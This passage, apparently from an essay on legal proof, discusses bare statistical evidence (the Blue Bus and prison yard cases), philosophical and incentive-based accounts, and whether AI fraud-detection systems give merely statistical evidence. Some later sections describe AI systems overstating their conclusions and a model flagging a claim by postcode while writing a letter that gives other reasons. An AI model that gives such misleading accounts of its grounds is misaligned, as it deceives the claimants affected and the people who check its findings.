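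In later work, Gardiner proposes that evidence proves a claim to a given standard only if it rules out every alternative that is relevant under that standard, and that stricter standards make more alternatives relevant. The traffic figures don't rule out that a red bus caused the accident, which is plainly a relevant alternative. But the fact that a witness said "blue" doesn't rule out that she lied or misremembered, and Fratantonio thinks these possibilities are too common to ignore. Gardiner could treat the evidence as the fact that the bus was blue, instead of the fact that the witness said so. That would rule out a red bus, but it would also make cross-examination pointless, since lawyers cross-examine witnesses to find out whether what they said is true.

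### Knowledge

Philosophers developed sensitivity, safety and relevant alternatives largely to explain what knowledge is. Some of them say that legal proof requires knowledge itself. Sarah Moss applies this to every standard of proof, because she thinks that statistics alone must be inadequate in civil trials for the same reason they are in criminal ones. In her account, proof beyond a reasonable doubt requires knowledge that the defendant is guilty, while proof by a preponderance of the evidence requires knowledge that the defendant is more likely than not to be liable.

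You can know that something is probable even if it turns out to be false. If you know on a dark morning that it will probably rain, a dry day doesn't make you wrong. Under the civil version of Moss's account, a court can therefore meet the standard and still reach a false verdict. It can't do so under the criminal version, because nobody can know that an innocent person is guilty. Blome-Tillmann avoids this result by requiring only that the evidence make it probable that the court knows.

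Moss denies that a court with the traffic figures in the Blue Bus case knows that the bus was probably blue. The case would otherwise seem to be a counterexample to her view. Knowing something requires ruling out the relevant possibilities, and she thinks morality helps determine which ones are relevant. Under her "rule of consideration", people forming a belief about someone should often keep in mind that this person may be an exception to a generalization. A witness can rule out an exception by reporting on this particular bus, but traffic figures can't.

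Smartt (2020), in *Reconsidering the rule of consideration*, agrees that Moss's account is elegant and promises to explain what is wrong with racial profiling, but rejects it because it depends crucially on the rule of consideration. This dependence matters in the Blue Bus case, where it is hard to see why anyone would owe such consideration to a bus company. A supporter of Moss could reply that every defendant deserves individual attention before a court takes its money, but that reply relies mostly on a principle of fairness, and it isn't clear what knowledge adds.

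The account does fit how courts treat reasonable doubt. According to a review of Moss's paper on Jotwell, an online law journal, courts routinely strike down attempts to define it as a degree of confidence or a probability of guilt.

A probability threshold can also be combined with knowledge. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that a person's evidence consists of everything they know. If a witness's word is enough for you to know that the bus was blue, then its being blue is part of your evidence and has a probability of 100%, which is higher than the traffic figures alone would give. Smith replies that this view of evidence has no real equivalent in court, where legal rules determine what counts as evidence.

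Even the comparison with lotteries is shakier than it seems. Fratantonio cites experiments in which people judged the belief that a ticket had lost more justified when the lottery was larger, though the researchers found no such effect on judgments about knowledge. She also notes that people can't always tell whether they know something, so a judge who understands the rule and sincerely asks "Do I know this?" may still get the answer wrong.

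### The story that the evidence supports

In *When Statistical Evidence Is not Specific Enough*, Di Bello argues that some statistics are inadequate as proof because they give too little detail about what happened. In his version of the prison yard case, 99 of 100 factory workers kill a guard, and the police arrest one worker at random. The figures make it 99% likely that he took part "by doing something or other." They don't show whether he held the guard or punched him, or whether anything he did contributed to the death. Di Bello argues that the evidence must support an accusation as specific as the charge requires. A prosecutor could offer a detailed story about this worker, but the figures wouldn't make that story likely.

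Eyewitness testimony can fail the same test. If someone robs a store on Fifth Avenue, testimony that the defendant was running along Fifth Avenue that day isn't enough to convict him. Di Bello also reports legal scholar David Kaye's anecdote about a drunk-driving trial. The arresting officer described the driver's breath and his performance in a roadside test, but the prosecutor offered no breathalyzer result. The jurors, who had expected one, acquitted.

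Specificity accounts less well for the Blue Bus case. A witness who saw only the color of the bus adds hardly any detail to the story and can't say who was driving or how carefully. Di Bello limits his argument to criminal trials and makes only tentative remarks about civil ones. He also accepts that nobody can say in advance how specific an accusation must be.

Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo go further and base proof entirely on comparing stories. Under their theory, relative plausibility, a plaintiff wins a civil case if the best available explanation of the evidence favors the plaintiff. A prosecutor must offer a plausible explanation that includes guilt, and there must be no plausible explanation consistent with innocence. The theory resembles actual trials, where each side usually presents its own version of events. It also fits research by the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid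 Hastie, who found that jurors tend to organize evidence into stories.

In the bus case, if a witness says a blue bus hit the victim, a good explanation is that one did, and it's usually a better explanation than a lie or a mistake. But a blue bus hitting her doesn't explain why the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses, because that would be true whichever bus hit her.

The legal scholar Edward Cheng has a mathematical theory with the same comparative structure. The plaintiff wins if the evidence is more probable under the plaintiff's story than under the defendant's:

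P(evidence | plaintiff's story) / P(evidence | defendant's story) > 1

The ratio is 4 for a witness who is right 80% of the time. It is 1 for the traffic figures, so the plaintiff loses.

Comparing stories also helps with an old puzzle about claims that have several parts. Suppose the victim must prove both that the bus was blue and that its driver was careless. If each has a 60% probability and the two are independent, she has proved each part by a preponderance, but the probability that both are true is only 36%. Her story is still more probable than any of the defendant's possible stories, which are that the bus was blue and the driver careful (24%), that it was red and the driver careless (24%), and that it was red and the driver careful (16%).

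The best explanation, at 36%, is also probably false, since the other three add up to 64%. Critics of explanation-based theories call this the problem of a bad lot, meaning that the best available explanation may not be a good one. Allen and Pardo answer this objection by letting a defendant argue several alternatives together. But if the defendant may combine all three, the victim loses 64 to 36, just as she would under a probability threshold.

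Base rates raise a similar difficulty. In the town where 95% of the buses are red, a witness's report of a blue bus still has a likelihood ratio of 4, so the plaintiff wins under Cheng's rule with only a 17% probability of being right. To avoid that, a court has to let the traffic figures affect how plausible each story is, but then it is hard to see why they shouldn't count in the Blue Bus case too. This is less of a problem for Allen than for most, because he denies that American law is averse to good statistics. He and Pardo instead stress that a figure depends on which group someone chooses to count. A company that owns 80% of a town's buses might run only half of the buses on a particular street after midnight.

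### Several statistics at once

Ross (2020), in *Legal proof and statistical conjunctions*, tests these accounts by giving the victim more than one statistic. The Blue Company runs 75% of the buses on a route and the Red Company 25%. The bus left marks that only one brand of tire could have made, and 90% of Blue's buses have that brand, compared with 5% of Red's. Police also find a hubcap on the road just after the crash. It is a type found on 96% of Blue's buses and 2% of Red's. There is no known connection between having the tires and having the hubcap. If these figures are independent within each fleet, the odds that the bus was Blue's are:

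3 (traffic) × 18 (tires) × 48 (hubcap) = 2,592 to 1

Ross uses a figure of 1 in 4,000, the chance that a randomly chosen bus belongs to Red and has both parts. Given the evidence, the probability that the bus was Red's is about 1 in 2,600. With either figure, he finds it hard to accept that the victim should get nothing, and he can add more statistics for anyone who still hesitates.

Ross's criminal example adds DNA evidence to the prison yard case. The 99 killers escape in one direction and the innocent prisoner in another. Police recapture one man, whose DNA matches the main profile on a knife left at the scene, with a one in ten million chance of a random match. Fingerprint examiners usually give an opinion that two prints match, but researchers are working on ways to state the probability of a random match instead. Ross notes that if bare statistics could never support a conviction, the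 same fingerprint might, oddly, be enough when an examiner gave an opinion but not when the examiner gave a probability.

Accounts that start from lotteries have trouble here. With one ticket in each, winning three 100-ticket lotteries in a row is as improbable as winning a single million-ticket lottery. It would be strange if you could know that you hadn't won all three small lotteries but not that you hadn't won the large one. If one lottery-like statistic can't give a court knowledge, safety or normic support, it isn't obvious how three can.

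Ross thinks sensitivity fares no better, because the evidence would have been the same if a Red bus had caused the accident. This seems to be a mistake if sensitivity depends on what would most probably have happened. Only one Red bus in a thousand has both the tires and the hubcap, so a Red bus would almost certainly have left different traces. Cheng's ratio also separates the cases, since it is 1 for the traffic figures and 864 for the tires and hubcap together. Ross objects that Blue's lawyer could fit the evidence perfectly by describing a Red bus with those tires and that hubcap. But a lawyer could defeat any witness in the same way, by saying that the witness mistook a red bus for a blue one. Cheng's theory therefore needs some limit on stories tailored to fit the evidence, whether that evidence is physical traces or testimony.

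Ross suspects that the difference is psychological. Tire marks and a lost hubcap make a vivid story, and rejecting it means imagining several coincidences. If the appeal of a good story is only a bias, courts should ignore it and treat many statistics the same way as a single one. But eyewitnesses also tell vivid stories, so the same bias could explain why people prefer eyewitnesses to traffic figures. That would undermine the reactions that all these accounts are meant to justify. The evidence for this explanation is incomplete, since ease of imagination explained only part of the effect in the experiments by Niedermeier and colleagues.

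### What the missing property would have to do

Fratantonio accepts, for the sake of argument, that the Blue Bus Company should lose against the witness and win against the traffic figures. She then sets three requirements for any property that is meant to explain this:

- **Value:** It must explain both verdicts, so the witness's evidence must have the property and the traffic figures must lack it.
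- **Function:** Requiring it must produce rules for managing the risk of error that suit the purposes of a trial. Parents could keep their children safe by never letting them leave the house, but that would defeat other aims of bringing them up.
- **Feasibility:** Courts must be able to apply those rules. A cyclist can't follow a rule against riding unless she is certain that no asteroid will hit her.

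Safety fails the feasibility test if it depends on facts like Hally's hallucinations, which the court can't discover. If it depends on how remote an error seems, a judge's prejudices can decide the case, which defeats the purpose of a trial. Normic support and relevant alternatives fail the value test because the witness's testimony doesn't meet those standards either. Fratantonio expects other accounts to fail in similar ways. She thinks philosophers have treated two questions as one: why traffic figures aren't enough proof, and why a witness's testimony is. She suggests the second may have a social or moral answer.

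Her value requirement is only as strong as the two verdicts behind it. Krauss would reject the verdict against the traffic figures, and an accurate enough statistic might persuade others to do the same. In *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, Ross suggests that there may be no single answer, and that whether statistics alone are enough depends on justice and policy in the particular case. The accounts can still be useful even if no single one is right, because each points to a different way a finding might be weak. The table turns them into questions for someone assessing a finding.

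| Account | Question to ask of a finding |
|---|---|
| Causal link | Did the fact help to produce the evidence, or share a cause with it? |
| Sensitivity | Would the fact-finder probably have decided differently if the claim had been false? |
| Safety | Could the finding easily have been wrong? |
| Normic support | If the finding is wrong, does the error need a special explanation? |
| Relevant alternatives | Which possibilities had to be ruled out, and did the evidence rule them out? |
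| Knowledge | Does the fact-finder know the claim, or at least know that it is probable? |
| Specificity | Does the evidence support an accusation as detailed as the charge requires? |
| Best explanation | Does any rival story explain the evidence as well? |

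## Could standards of proof serve aims other than truth?

Philosophers who defend rejecting traffic figures as proof mostly look for a flaw in the figures as evidence. Some legal scholars look instead at the effects of rejecting them. A rule of proof can influence how people behave before any trial, what the public learns from one, and who bears the harm from the court's mistakes. If those effects matter enough, a court could have good reason to reject accurate evidence.

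### Incentives

Enoch and Fisher, in *Sense and “Sensitivity”*, argue that courts' reluctance to use statistics is justified because relying on them weakens the incentive to obey the law, and that no theory of knowledge can justify this reluctance. For example, John is deciding whether to buy a stadium ticket and expects 98% of the crowd to be gatecrashers. His own choice will barely change that figure, so if courts rely on it alone, he will lose in court whether he pays or not. If nearly everyone else had paid, he would win even if he climbed the fence. In both cases, buying a ticket wouldn't change the verdict, so the prospect of going to court gives him no reason to pay.

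Suppose a ticket costs $20 and a gatecrasher who loses in court pays $100. When the court relies on the crowd figure, gatecrashing costs John $100 and buying a ticket costs him $120. Raising the penalty to $1,000 wouldn't help, because he would pay it in both cases. Now suppose the court relies on a steward who can tell gatecrashers from paying spectators 90% of the time. Gatecrashing then costs John $90 on average. Buying a ticket costs him $30 on average, which is the $20 price plus a 10% chance of wrongly having to pay $100, so he is better off buying one.

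Enoch and Fisher borrow the idea from the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico, who used it to explain why American courts generally don't let prosecutors prove guilt by showing that a defendant has a bad character. A man with a violent past can't change it when he is deciding whether to start a fight. If his past will help convict him whatever he does, he has less to lose by fighting.

Improving incentives can make verdicts much less accurate. In a crowd of 1,000 with 980 gatecrashers, a court that relied on the figure would hold everyone liable and make 20 mistakes. A court that relied on the steward would make about 100, clearing 98 gatecrashers and holding 2 people who paid liable. Combining the two kinds of evidence wouldn't give John an incentive to pay. If the steward said that John had paid, the odds that he gatecrashed would fall from 49 to 1 to about 5 to 1, or a probability of 84%, so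 he would still lose under the preponderance standard. The extra mistakes from relying on the steward might be worth accepting if fewer people gatecrashed the next event as a result.

But ignoring the figure helps only if the court has other evidence. With no steward and nothing else to rely on, neither John nor actual gatecrashers would ever have to pay. The rule might still do some good by pushing the organizers to issue tickets.

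The 2013 draft of Enoch and Fisher's *Statistical Evidence* applies the same reasoning to the bus companies. A company's incentive to drive carefully depends on how much more likely a court is to hold it liable if it is careless than if it is careful, and the draft argues that relying on traffic shares narrows this difference for both companies. This is right about the Red Bus Company, which would never pay for an accident involving an unidentified bus. It is less convincing about Blue Bus. John can't stop the other spectators from gatecrashing, but Blue Bus can prevent some of its own accidents and so avoid paying for them. It would also pay for Red's accidents, but that doesn't reduce what it saves by being careful. If a court rejected the traffic figures and had no other evidence, neither company would have to pay for such accidents.

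Enoch and Fisher accept that there is no practical reason to reject the statistics where the incentives are absent or something else outweighs them. They suggest that admissibility should depend on the type of misconduct. Their argument also gives sensitivity a practical use, since John has a reason to buy a ticket only if doing so would change the court's decision.

### Verdicts that the public can accept

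In his 1985 article *The Evidence or the Event?*, Charles Nesson, who devised the prison yard case, argued that the public should be able to take a verdict as a statement about an event, and not merely about the evidence. People who take a guilty verdict to mean that the prisoner killed the guard learn not to kill, but if they take it to mean only that the evidence was strong enough, they learn not to leave strong evidence behind.

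A verdict is easier to treat as a statement about the event when it rests on a witness's testimony. The jurors saw her and believed her, and people outside the courtroom have no obvious figure for second-guessing them. When the verdict rests on traffic figures, anyone can see a 20% chance that the Blue Bus Company had nothing to do with the accident, so a verdict against it looks like a bet.

*Statistical Evidence* objects that it is nearly impossible to establish what the public would accept. Wells's mock jurors lend Nesson some support, but their refusal to hold a bus company liable doesn't show that liability verdicts would make anyone less willing to obey the law. The draft also questions whether courts should cater to public opinion here. If people have no good reason to distrust statistics, their distrust is a prejudice, and if they do, that reason would justify the rule by itself.

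Nesson's view also has trouble with confident verdicts based on poor evidence. Suppose a witness makes up a convincing story about the blue bus, and nobody ever finds out. The public takes the verdict as a statement about the accident and concludes that careless bus companies have to pay. If only public acceptance matters, this verdict is as good as a true one and better than one based on traffic figures, even though the figures were much more likely to be right.

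Nesson could reply that people accept verdicts because they believe courts are trying to find the truth, and that exposed mistakes would destroy this belief. That gives courts a reason to be accurate where their mistakes are likely to be exposed, but a much weaker reason where nobody will ever learn the true answer.

An AI system could easily produce such verdicts. The insurer might tell the woman with the missing bracelet that 80% of claims like hers are fraudulent. Or it might send her a fluent letter describing how she opened the window herself and emptied her drawers onto the floor. The letter would read like a statement about an event, even if the system's only evidence was the 80% figure. To condemn the letter, Nesson would have to require that people have good grounds for accepting a finding, and he would then need a separate account of what counts as good grounds.

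### Tribe on numbers in the courtroom

*Trial by Mathematics* (Tribe, 1971) responded to a proposal by Michael Finkelstein and William Fairley to help jurors with probability. Jurors would first estimate the probability of guilt from the ordinary evidence. An expert would then show them a table of how far a forensic match should raise that estimate. In their example, a palm print like the defendant's is on the knife that killed his girlfriend, and one person in a thousand has such a print. A juror who initially put the probability of guilt at 25% should raise it to 99.7%.

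Tribe pointed out that this calculation leaves out whatever is hard to quantify, such as the chance that the killer wore gloves or that someone framed the defendant. If a guilty defendant had a 10% chance of leaving no matching print, and an innocent one had a 10% chance of being framed, the final figure would drop from 99.7% to 75%. He feared that jurors would give the impressive number too much weight and neglect everything it left out, including whether the defendant intended to kill.

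Better arithmetic could fix some of that, but Tribe thought open quantification would harm a trial even if the numbers were right. Among other things, it would undermine the presumption of innocence. Tribe understood the presumption as a commitment to treat the accused as innocent, not as an estimate of the probability of guilt, so jurors can honor it even if they suspect that most defendants are guilty. But a juror who has to put a number on guilt before hearing the defense can't also suspend judgment until the end.

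Tribe had a similar worry about reasonable doubt. A jury that convicts at a 95% probability of guilt announces that it will accept a one-in-twenty risk of punishing an innocent person. Tribe acknowledged that every criminal justice system makes mistakes, but he saw a great difference between making them despite trying to be certain and telling jurors to aim for a particular error rate. This is a better argument than Niall's complaint about tolerating a percentage of wrongful convictions, because it concerns what jurors are trying to do. Tribe limited it to criminal trials, and perhaps only to serious ones.

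Finally, he described a lawsuit as partly a ritual for settling conflicts peacefully. Jurors who felt that a formula had made the decision might stop using their intuition and their sense of the community's values, and the public would find the law even more alien. He acknowledged that highly technical disputes might be different, since accuracy could matter more there than public understanding.

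Tribe thought that statistics alone could sometimes win a civil case. He thought that a plaintiff with no other evidence should have to explain why she had none. If her explanation was satisfactory, the probability was high enough, and the defendant offered no believable evidence in reply, he saw "no defensible alternative" to ruling for her. A victim whom the bus had knocked unconscious might therefore win against the Blue Bus Company.

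### Fairness to the person who loses

Adams (2023), in *Bare Statistical Evidence and the Right to Security*, objects that the incentive argument overlooks why holding John liable is wrong: it wrongs John. Adams compares what a court owes a defendant with friendship. A real friend, unlike a fair-weather one, would treat you well even when it was inconvenient. Likewise, a state that puts people on trial must be disposed, across a range of possible circumstances, to avoid wrongfully harming them. A court that relies on the crowd figure might happen to be right about John, but its method would not have protected him if he had paid.

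The legal scholar Hock Lai Ho, whom Adams quotes, makes a similar complaint more bluntly: "we gamble on the facts at his expense." *Statistical Evidence* replies that courts do this whenever they rely on fallible evidence, including eyewitness testimony. It also argues that John would be held liable for gatecrashing, not for belonging to a group, and that the crowd figure would only be the court's reason for thinking he did it.

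A more concrete complaint is about who bears the court's mistakes. If Blue Bus pays for every unidentified bus in 100 accidents, the court is wrong about 20 times, always at Blue Bus's expense. In the town where the companies have equal fleets and a witness is right 80% of the time, the court also makes about 20 mistakes, but each company wrongly pays for about 10 accidents. The difference is larger at the stadium, where all 20 people who bought tickets lose in court if it relies on the crowd figure, but about 2 lose if it relies on the steward.

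Courts can sometimes divide losses among defendants without finding out which one caused each injury. Under market-share liability, which the California Supreme Court adopted for some drug cases in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), each manufacturer pays in proportion to its share of the market. If a court did this with the buses, Blue would pay 80% of each victim's losses and Red 20%. If both companies drove equally safely, each would pay about as much in total as the losses it caused, but every judgment would charge one company for an accident it didn't cause.

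Fairness may also require that people can answer what others say against them. John could ask the steward how far away he was standing and how good the light was. He could answer the crowd figure by disputing the count or swearing that he paid, but a gatecrasher could swear to that too. Nunn (2015), in *The Incompatibility of Due Process and Naked Statistical Evidence*, argues that a verdict resting only on numbers can offend deep-rooted ideas of fairness, especially if the numbers don't form a coherent story. He thinks this happens in at least one situation, and he notes that the legal tradition has emphasized fairness even above absolute accuracy.

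Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, agrees that giving the parties a say is valuable in itself. But he holds that there is always some reason to want accurate verdicts, even when other values outweigh it, so whether a gain in accuracy justifies what is given up for it depends on the setting. A right to be heard also doesn't settle how much proof is enough. A court could listen to everything John had to say and still hold him liable because of the crowd figure.

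### Shaviro's reply

Shaviro dismisses five moral arguments for rejecting bare statistics, including Tribe's about acknowledged uncertainty, Ho's about gambling, and the claim that courts should treat defendants as unique individuals. He thinks all five come from a wish to make the risk of error less obvious, which he calls "squeamishness rather than coherent morality."

Another of the five is that relying on statistics guarantees that innocent people will suffer, as when a court convicts all 25 prisoners in the yard. *Statistical Evidence* answers with a variation on the stadium case in which all but one of the spectators escape before the police arrive. Convicting the one who remains wouldn't guarantee a wrongful conviction, but most people would be just as reluctant to do it.

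Shaviro's charge is most damaging to Nesson, whose argument is openly about how verdicts look. It also counts against Tribe, since an innocent prisoner is no better off if the jury never calculated the risk of error. Tribe could reply that jurors who aim for certainty will demand more evidence than jurors who aim for 95%, but he offers no experiment to support that prediction.

The charge doesn't apply to every complaint about fairness. For example, the Blue Bus Company would pay for Red's accidents whether or not anyone published the court's error rate. It also doesn't apply to the incentive argument, which isn't among Shaviro's five, because John would still have no reason to buy a ticket if everyone knew how often the court was wrong.

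### What an accuracy score would leave out

Even if someone could measure the accuracy of the insurer's AI system, the score wouldn't show how much a claimant's honesty affects the result, which should also be measured if incentives matter. At the stadium, relying on the crowd figure gives the right result 98% of the time, but paying for a ticket doesn't lower John's chance of losing. The steward is right only 90% of the time, but with his testimony, paying lowers John's chance of losing from 90% to 10%. The corresponding measure for the insurer is how much more likely the system is to find fraud when a claimant is dishonest than when the claimant is honest. If the system relies mainly on the claimant's neighborhood, that difference could be small even though the system is usually right.

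Nesson is concerned with how people understand a finding and whether it leads them to follow the rules. Researchers could study both with surveys, without knowing which findings were true. But people might approve of a finding only because the letter telling them about it was well written, so researchers would also need to ask whether they still accepted the finding after learning what it was based on.

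Tribe would care about when and how a number entered the decision. An insurer's employee who sees a fraud score of 80% before reading the woman's account already has a reason to doubt her. Two insurers could use equally accurate systems but introduce the scores at different points and in different ways.

An overall score would also hide who bears the mistakes. One system might spread its wrongful findings across all honest claimants, while another with the same accuracy concentrated them on those who had no receipts. Counting those mistakes would require the true answers. But a tester could check whether claimants had a fair chance to reply without knowing those answers, for example by finding out whether the insurer had told the woman with the missing bracelet why it suspected her and whether anyone read her angry letter.

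## Is an AI system's conclusion merely statistical evidence?

If the insurer did tell the woman with the missing bracelet why it suspected her, an honest explanation would depend on what its AI system had looked at. Several kinds of system could have marked her claim as fraudulent. They all rely on patterns in past data, but that doesn't make every answer they give a bare statistic, like the Blue Bus Company's share of the traffic, because a witness's reliability is also a pattern in past data. It is more useful to ask whether the system's answer would have been different if the facts had been different, and what the insurer can learn from that answer about this particular claim.

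### Three systems that could reach the same answer

Suppose the insurer uses a fraud score computed from her profile. The software compares her postcode, age, length of policy and number of earlier claims with those of past claimants. All of these facts predate the burglary, so her score would be the same whether she lost a bracelet or invented one. The score measures how often claims by people like her have been marked as fraudulent, which makes it bare statistical evidence.

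Now suppose that the window frame has pry marks, and software compares a scan of them with a screwdriver from the claimant's garage. A different tool would probably have left different marks, and the software would then have reported no match. Its output is still a probability and can be wrong, but it concerns this window. Even so, a match would show only which tool opened the window. If a burglar took the screwdriver from an unlocked garage, the software would report the same match even though the claim was honest. An output can therefore depend closely on one fact in a dispute but hardly at all on the fact that decides it.

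Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023), in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, also argue that software can offer more than bare statistics, because some of the probabilities it computes are a different kind of evidence and can meet the standard of proof. But they see problems with predictions of reoffending like the one in *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin case in which a judge saw a defendant's risk score before sentencing him.

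A language model that reads the whole file is harder to classify. The file contains her postcode and her earlier claims, but also the police report, photographs of the bedroom and each description she gave of the bracelet. Her descriptions would probably have varied more if she had invented the bracelet, so a model that relied on that variation would be using an effect of the lie itself. A model that relied on her postcode would be using the same kind of evidence as a profile score, even if it wrote better prose. Nobody can tell from the model's letter which of these it relied on, but a tester can change one detail in the file and see whether the answer changes.

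It also wouldn't help much if the letter condemned profiling. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) builds on earlier experiments in which people criticized someone for using a base rate they would have used themselves. The models in the study solved base-rate problems well but showed a similar inconsistency when judging a person who had made the same kind of inference.

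In *Can Generative AI Produce Novel Evidence?*, Khosrowi and Finn argue that when archaeologists use generative AI to reconstruct destroyed artifacts, the outputs can at least count as higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about what other evidence supports. The same could be true of a model's conclusion about the claim. But an employee who noticed the changing descriptions and then treated the model's conclusion as a further reason for suspicion might be counting the same evidence twice.

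Language models can also find the right answer and still claim too much. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026) measured how often models acting as investigators overstated their conclusions. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, identified the cause in 89% of 64 cases but overstated its conclusions in 55%. It identified the cause without overstating anything in only 42%. A model that the researchers had trained for the task identified the cause in 68% of cases, so a tester who scored only the causes would have preferred Gemini. But the trained model overstated its conclusions in only 11% of cases and identified the cause without overstating anything in 63%.

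### What the error rates leave out

Suppose that all three systems have the same error rates. Each receives 100,000 claims, 2% of them fraudulent. It detects 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, though a profile score would rarely be this accurate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Honest claims | 980 | 97,020 | 98,000 |

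Of the 2,780 flags, 1,800 are correct, so a flag is about 65% likely to be right. If the usual civil standard of "more likely than not" is read as a probability, an insurer that refused every flagged claim would meet it while treating 980 honest people as frauds. If a wrongful finding is ten times as bad as a missed one, Kaplan's formula requires a probability of about 91%, far above the flag's 65%.

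Overall accuracy makes the system look better than this. It classifies 98.8% of the claims correctly, but a system that never flagged anything would classify 98% correctly. The 65% depends on how common fraud is. If fewer than about 1.1% of claims were fraudulent, most flags would be wrong.

The table would be the same for all three systems, but an honest claimant would have reason to care which one the insurer used. The 1% false alarm rate is an average over all honest claimants. A fixed profile score flags 980 honest people because of their details, and it will flag their next honest claim too if those details stay the same. Software that occasionally misreads a pry mark is more likely to make its next mistake about somebody else.

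### Chiao's defense of algorithms

Chiao thinks the long-run error rates can answer the objection to statistics. His target is the unease that many people would feel about replacing judges with algorithms, however fair and transparent the algorithms became. His argument has four steps:

1. There is always a reason to want accurate verdicts, though other values can outweigh it. He calls this the "Anodyne Thought" because hardly anyone would deny it.
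2. If an algorithm makes verdicts more accurate, there is therefore a reason to use it. Someone who wants to rule algorithms out altogether has to do more than point out that trials serve other values too.
3. The best basis for ruling them out is what he calls the "Powerful Intuition," that proving a claim about most people who resemble you is very different from proving it about you.
4. The main ways of defending that intuition fail, so the reason to use accurate algorithms stands.

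The third step can't rest on algorithms' use of generalizations, because judges use them too. Chiao compares a bail algorithm that uses age, sex and the alleged offense with a judge who considers the defendant's demeanor, drug problems and lack of a steady job. The judge also relies on generalizations about people with those features, but they come from personal experience, while researchers have tested the algorithm's.

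He also shows that the intuition can hurt the people it seems to protect. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man on death row in Georgia offered statistics showing that killers of white victims were far more likely to be sentenced to death than killers of Black victims. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him 5–4, holding that even sound statistics would not show that any official had discriminated in his case.

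The fourth step concerns the demand that evidence track the truth. Enoch and his co-authors express this demand as sensitivity in the philosophers' sense, which is all or nothing and applies to one case at a time. Chiao replaces it with "diagnosticity," the degree to which a method separates true claims from false ones over many cases. A method that fails the sensitivity test in a single case might still produce more true verdicts overall.

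He applies this to a prison yard in which 99 of 100 prisoners attack a guard. The rule "everyone in the yard is guilty" catches all 99 attackers but clears nobody. Now suppose the police had begun by suspecting the whole town, another 9,900 people. The same rule catches the same 99 attackers and clears 9,900 of the 9,901 innocent people, so it looks excellent at telling the guilty from the innocent. How good a rule looks depends on whom the police had reason to suspect beforehand. Chiao concedes that clearing people who were never really in question should not count in a rule's favor.

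This concession matters for the insurer. Suppose that all but 5,000 of the 98,000 honest claimants have photographs and repair bills, so no sensible system would flag them. All 980 wrong flags then fall on the 5,000 without receipts. An honest claimant without receipts has about a 20% chance of being flagged, even though the insurer can truthfully advertise a false alarm rate of 1%.

Chiao also considers a defense of the intuition based on the rule of law. Under this defense, courts must check that the state has the power to punish this defendant, not just most people like him. He replies that the rule of law also requires courts to treat like cases alike, and they can do that only by generalizing. Courts may also not be the only possible safeguard. If speed cameras became reliable enough, their accuracy could protect drivers from arbitrary fines better than a judge who heard a police officer's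 explanation. He doubts that the incentive argument is generally decisive, since many people never expect to end up in court and most have moral reasons not to attack a prison guard.

His argument is persuasive where somebody can measure the error rates, but it is much less useful in disputes where nobody confirms the answer. Diagnosticity is a set of error rates, and calculating them requires knowing which claims were true. The first two steps give the insurer a reason to use a more accurate system but no way to find out which system that is. Testing what a system responds to doesn't require knowing which claims were true.

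### The objection that a judge must understand

Some legal scholars think accuracy is the wrong place to start, because a judge has to understand the evidence, apply the law to it and give reasons that are part of how they reached the decision. A system can do none of this and still produce a text that lawyers mistake for a judgment. Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen make a related point using Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely behaving in accordance with one. A machine that predicted every verdict correctly might only be behaving in accordance with the law.

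If this is right, lower error rates won't solve the problem. Chiao could agree that a machine doesn't understand the law as a judge does and still ask why a defendant should accept a greater risk of a wrongful verdict for the sake of being understood. Basing the objection on particular things language models can't do, such as noticing a contradiction in testimony, is also risky, because a better model may be able to do them.

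The part about reasons is harder to dismiss. If the insurer's model flagged the claim because of the woman's postcode and then wrote a letter about her changing descriptions, the letter would be misleading even if she had lied. She could spend weeks explaining the descriptions without ever addressing the postcode. Human judges can also give reasons that weren't their real ones, and nobody can observe their thoughts to check. But this is a reason to test both judges and machines, and a machine is easier to test because a tester can give it the same case many times.

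Critics of AI judges also doubt that software can read a witness's feelings from her face or voice. Nobody can properly measure the software's accuracy, because there is no reliable record of what she felt, and her own report is suspect when she has a case to win. This is a reason not to rely on such software, and equally a reason not to rely on a judge who claims to be able to tell that someone is lying by looking at them.

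### Some burglary and this burglary

A profile can perform well across many cases and yet be the same whether a particular defendant is guilty or innocent. To explain this, Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026), in *Profiling vs. Case-Specific Evidence*, distinguish the generic hypothesis that a person commits a certain type of crime at some point from the specific hypothesis that the person committed the crime in question. They argue that a profile may support the generic hypothesis but is not evidence of guilt, because a criminal trial is about the specific one.

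Their numerical example has four types of burglary, each accounting for a quarter of the total. The share of burglars with an earlier conviction differs between them:

| Type of burglary | Burglars with an earlier conviction |
|---|---|
| Wealthy area, daytime | 40% |
| Wealthy area, night | 70% |
| Low-income area, daytime | 90% |
| Low-income area, night | 95% |

On average, about 74% of burglars have an earlier conviction. If 1% of the general population has one, the likelihood ratio for "this person committed some burglary" is 74% divided by 1%, or 74. But suppose the burglary took place in a wealthy area during the day. Only 40% of those burglars have an earlier conviction, so the likelihood ratio for "this person committed this burglary" is 40. The first ratio is higher because it averages in other types of burglary, where earlier convictions are more common. Di Bello and colleagues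 say that a court can't assign a value to the second ratio without knowing the type of burglary.

The example supports a weaker conclusion than the one the paper draws. Every type of burglary in the table gives a likelihood ratio of at least 40, which is still large. A court that didn't know the type would be unsure how strong the evidence was, but would have no reason to call it worthless. Elsewhere, the paper describes the specific ratio as close to one, which is hard to reconcile with its own figure of 40.

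Even so, a ratio of 40 proves very little by itself. In a town of 50,000 adults, 500 would have an earlier conviction. If there is a 40% chance that the burglar is one of them, each has a 0.08% chance of being guilty, or 1 in 1,250. The ratio also depends on whom the court compares the defendant with. Suppose the police drew up a list of suspects from their files, so that half of the innocent people on it have earlier convictions. The ratio among those suspects is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8, so the conviction counts slightly in the defendant's favor.

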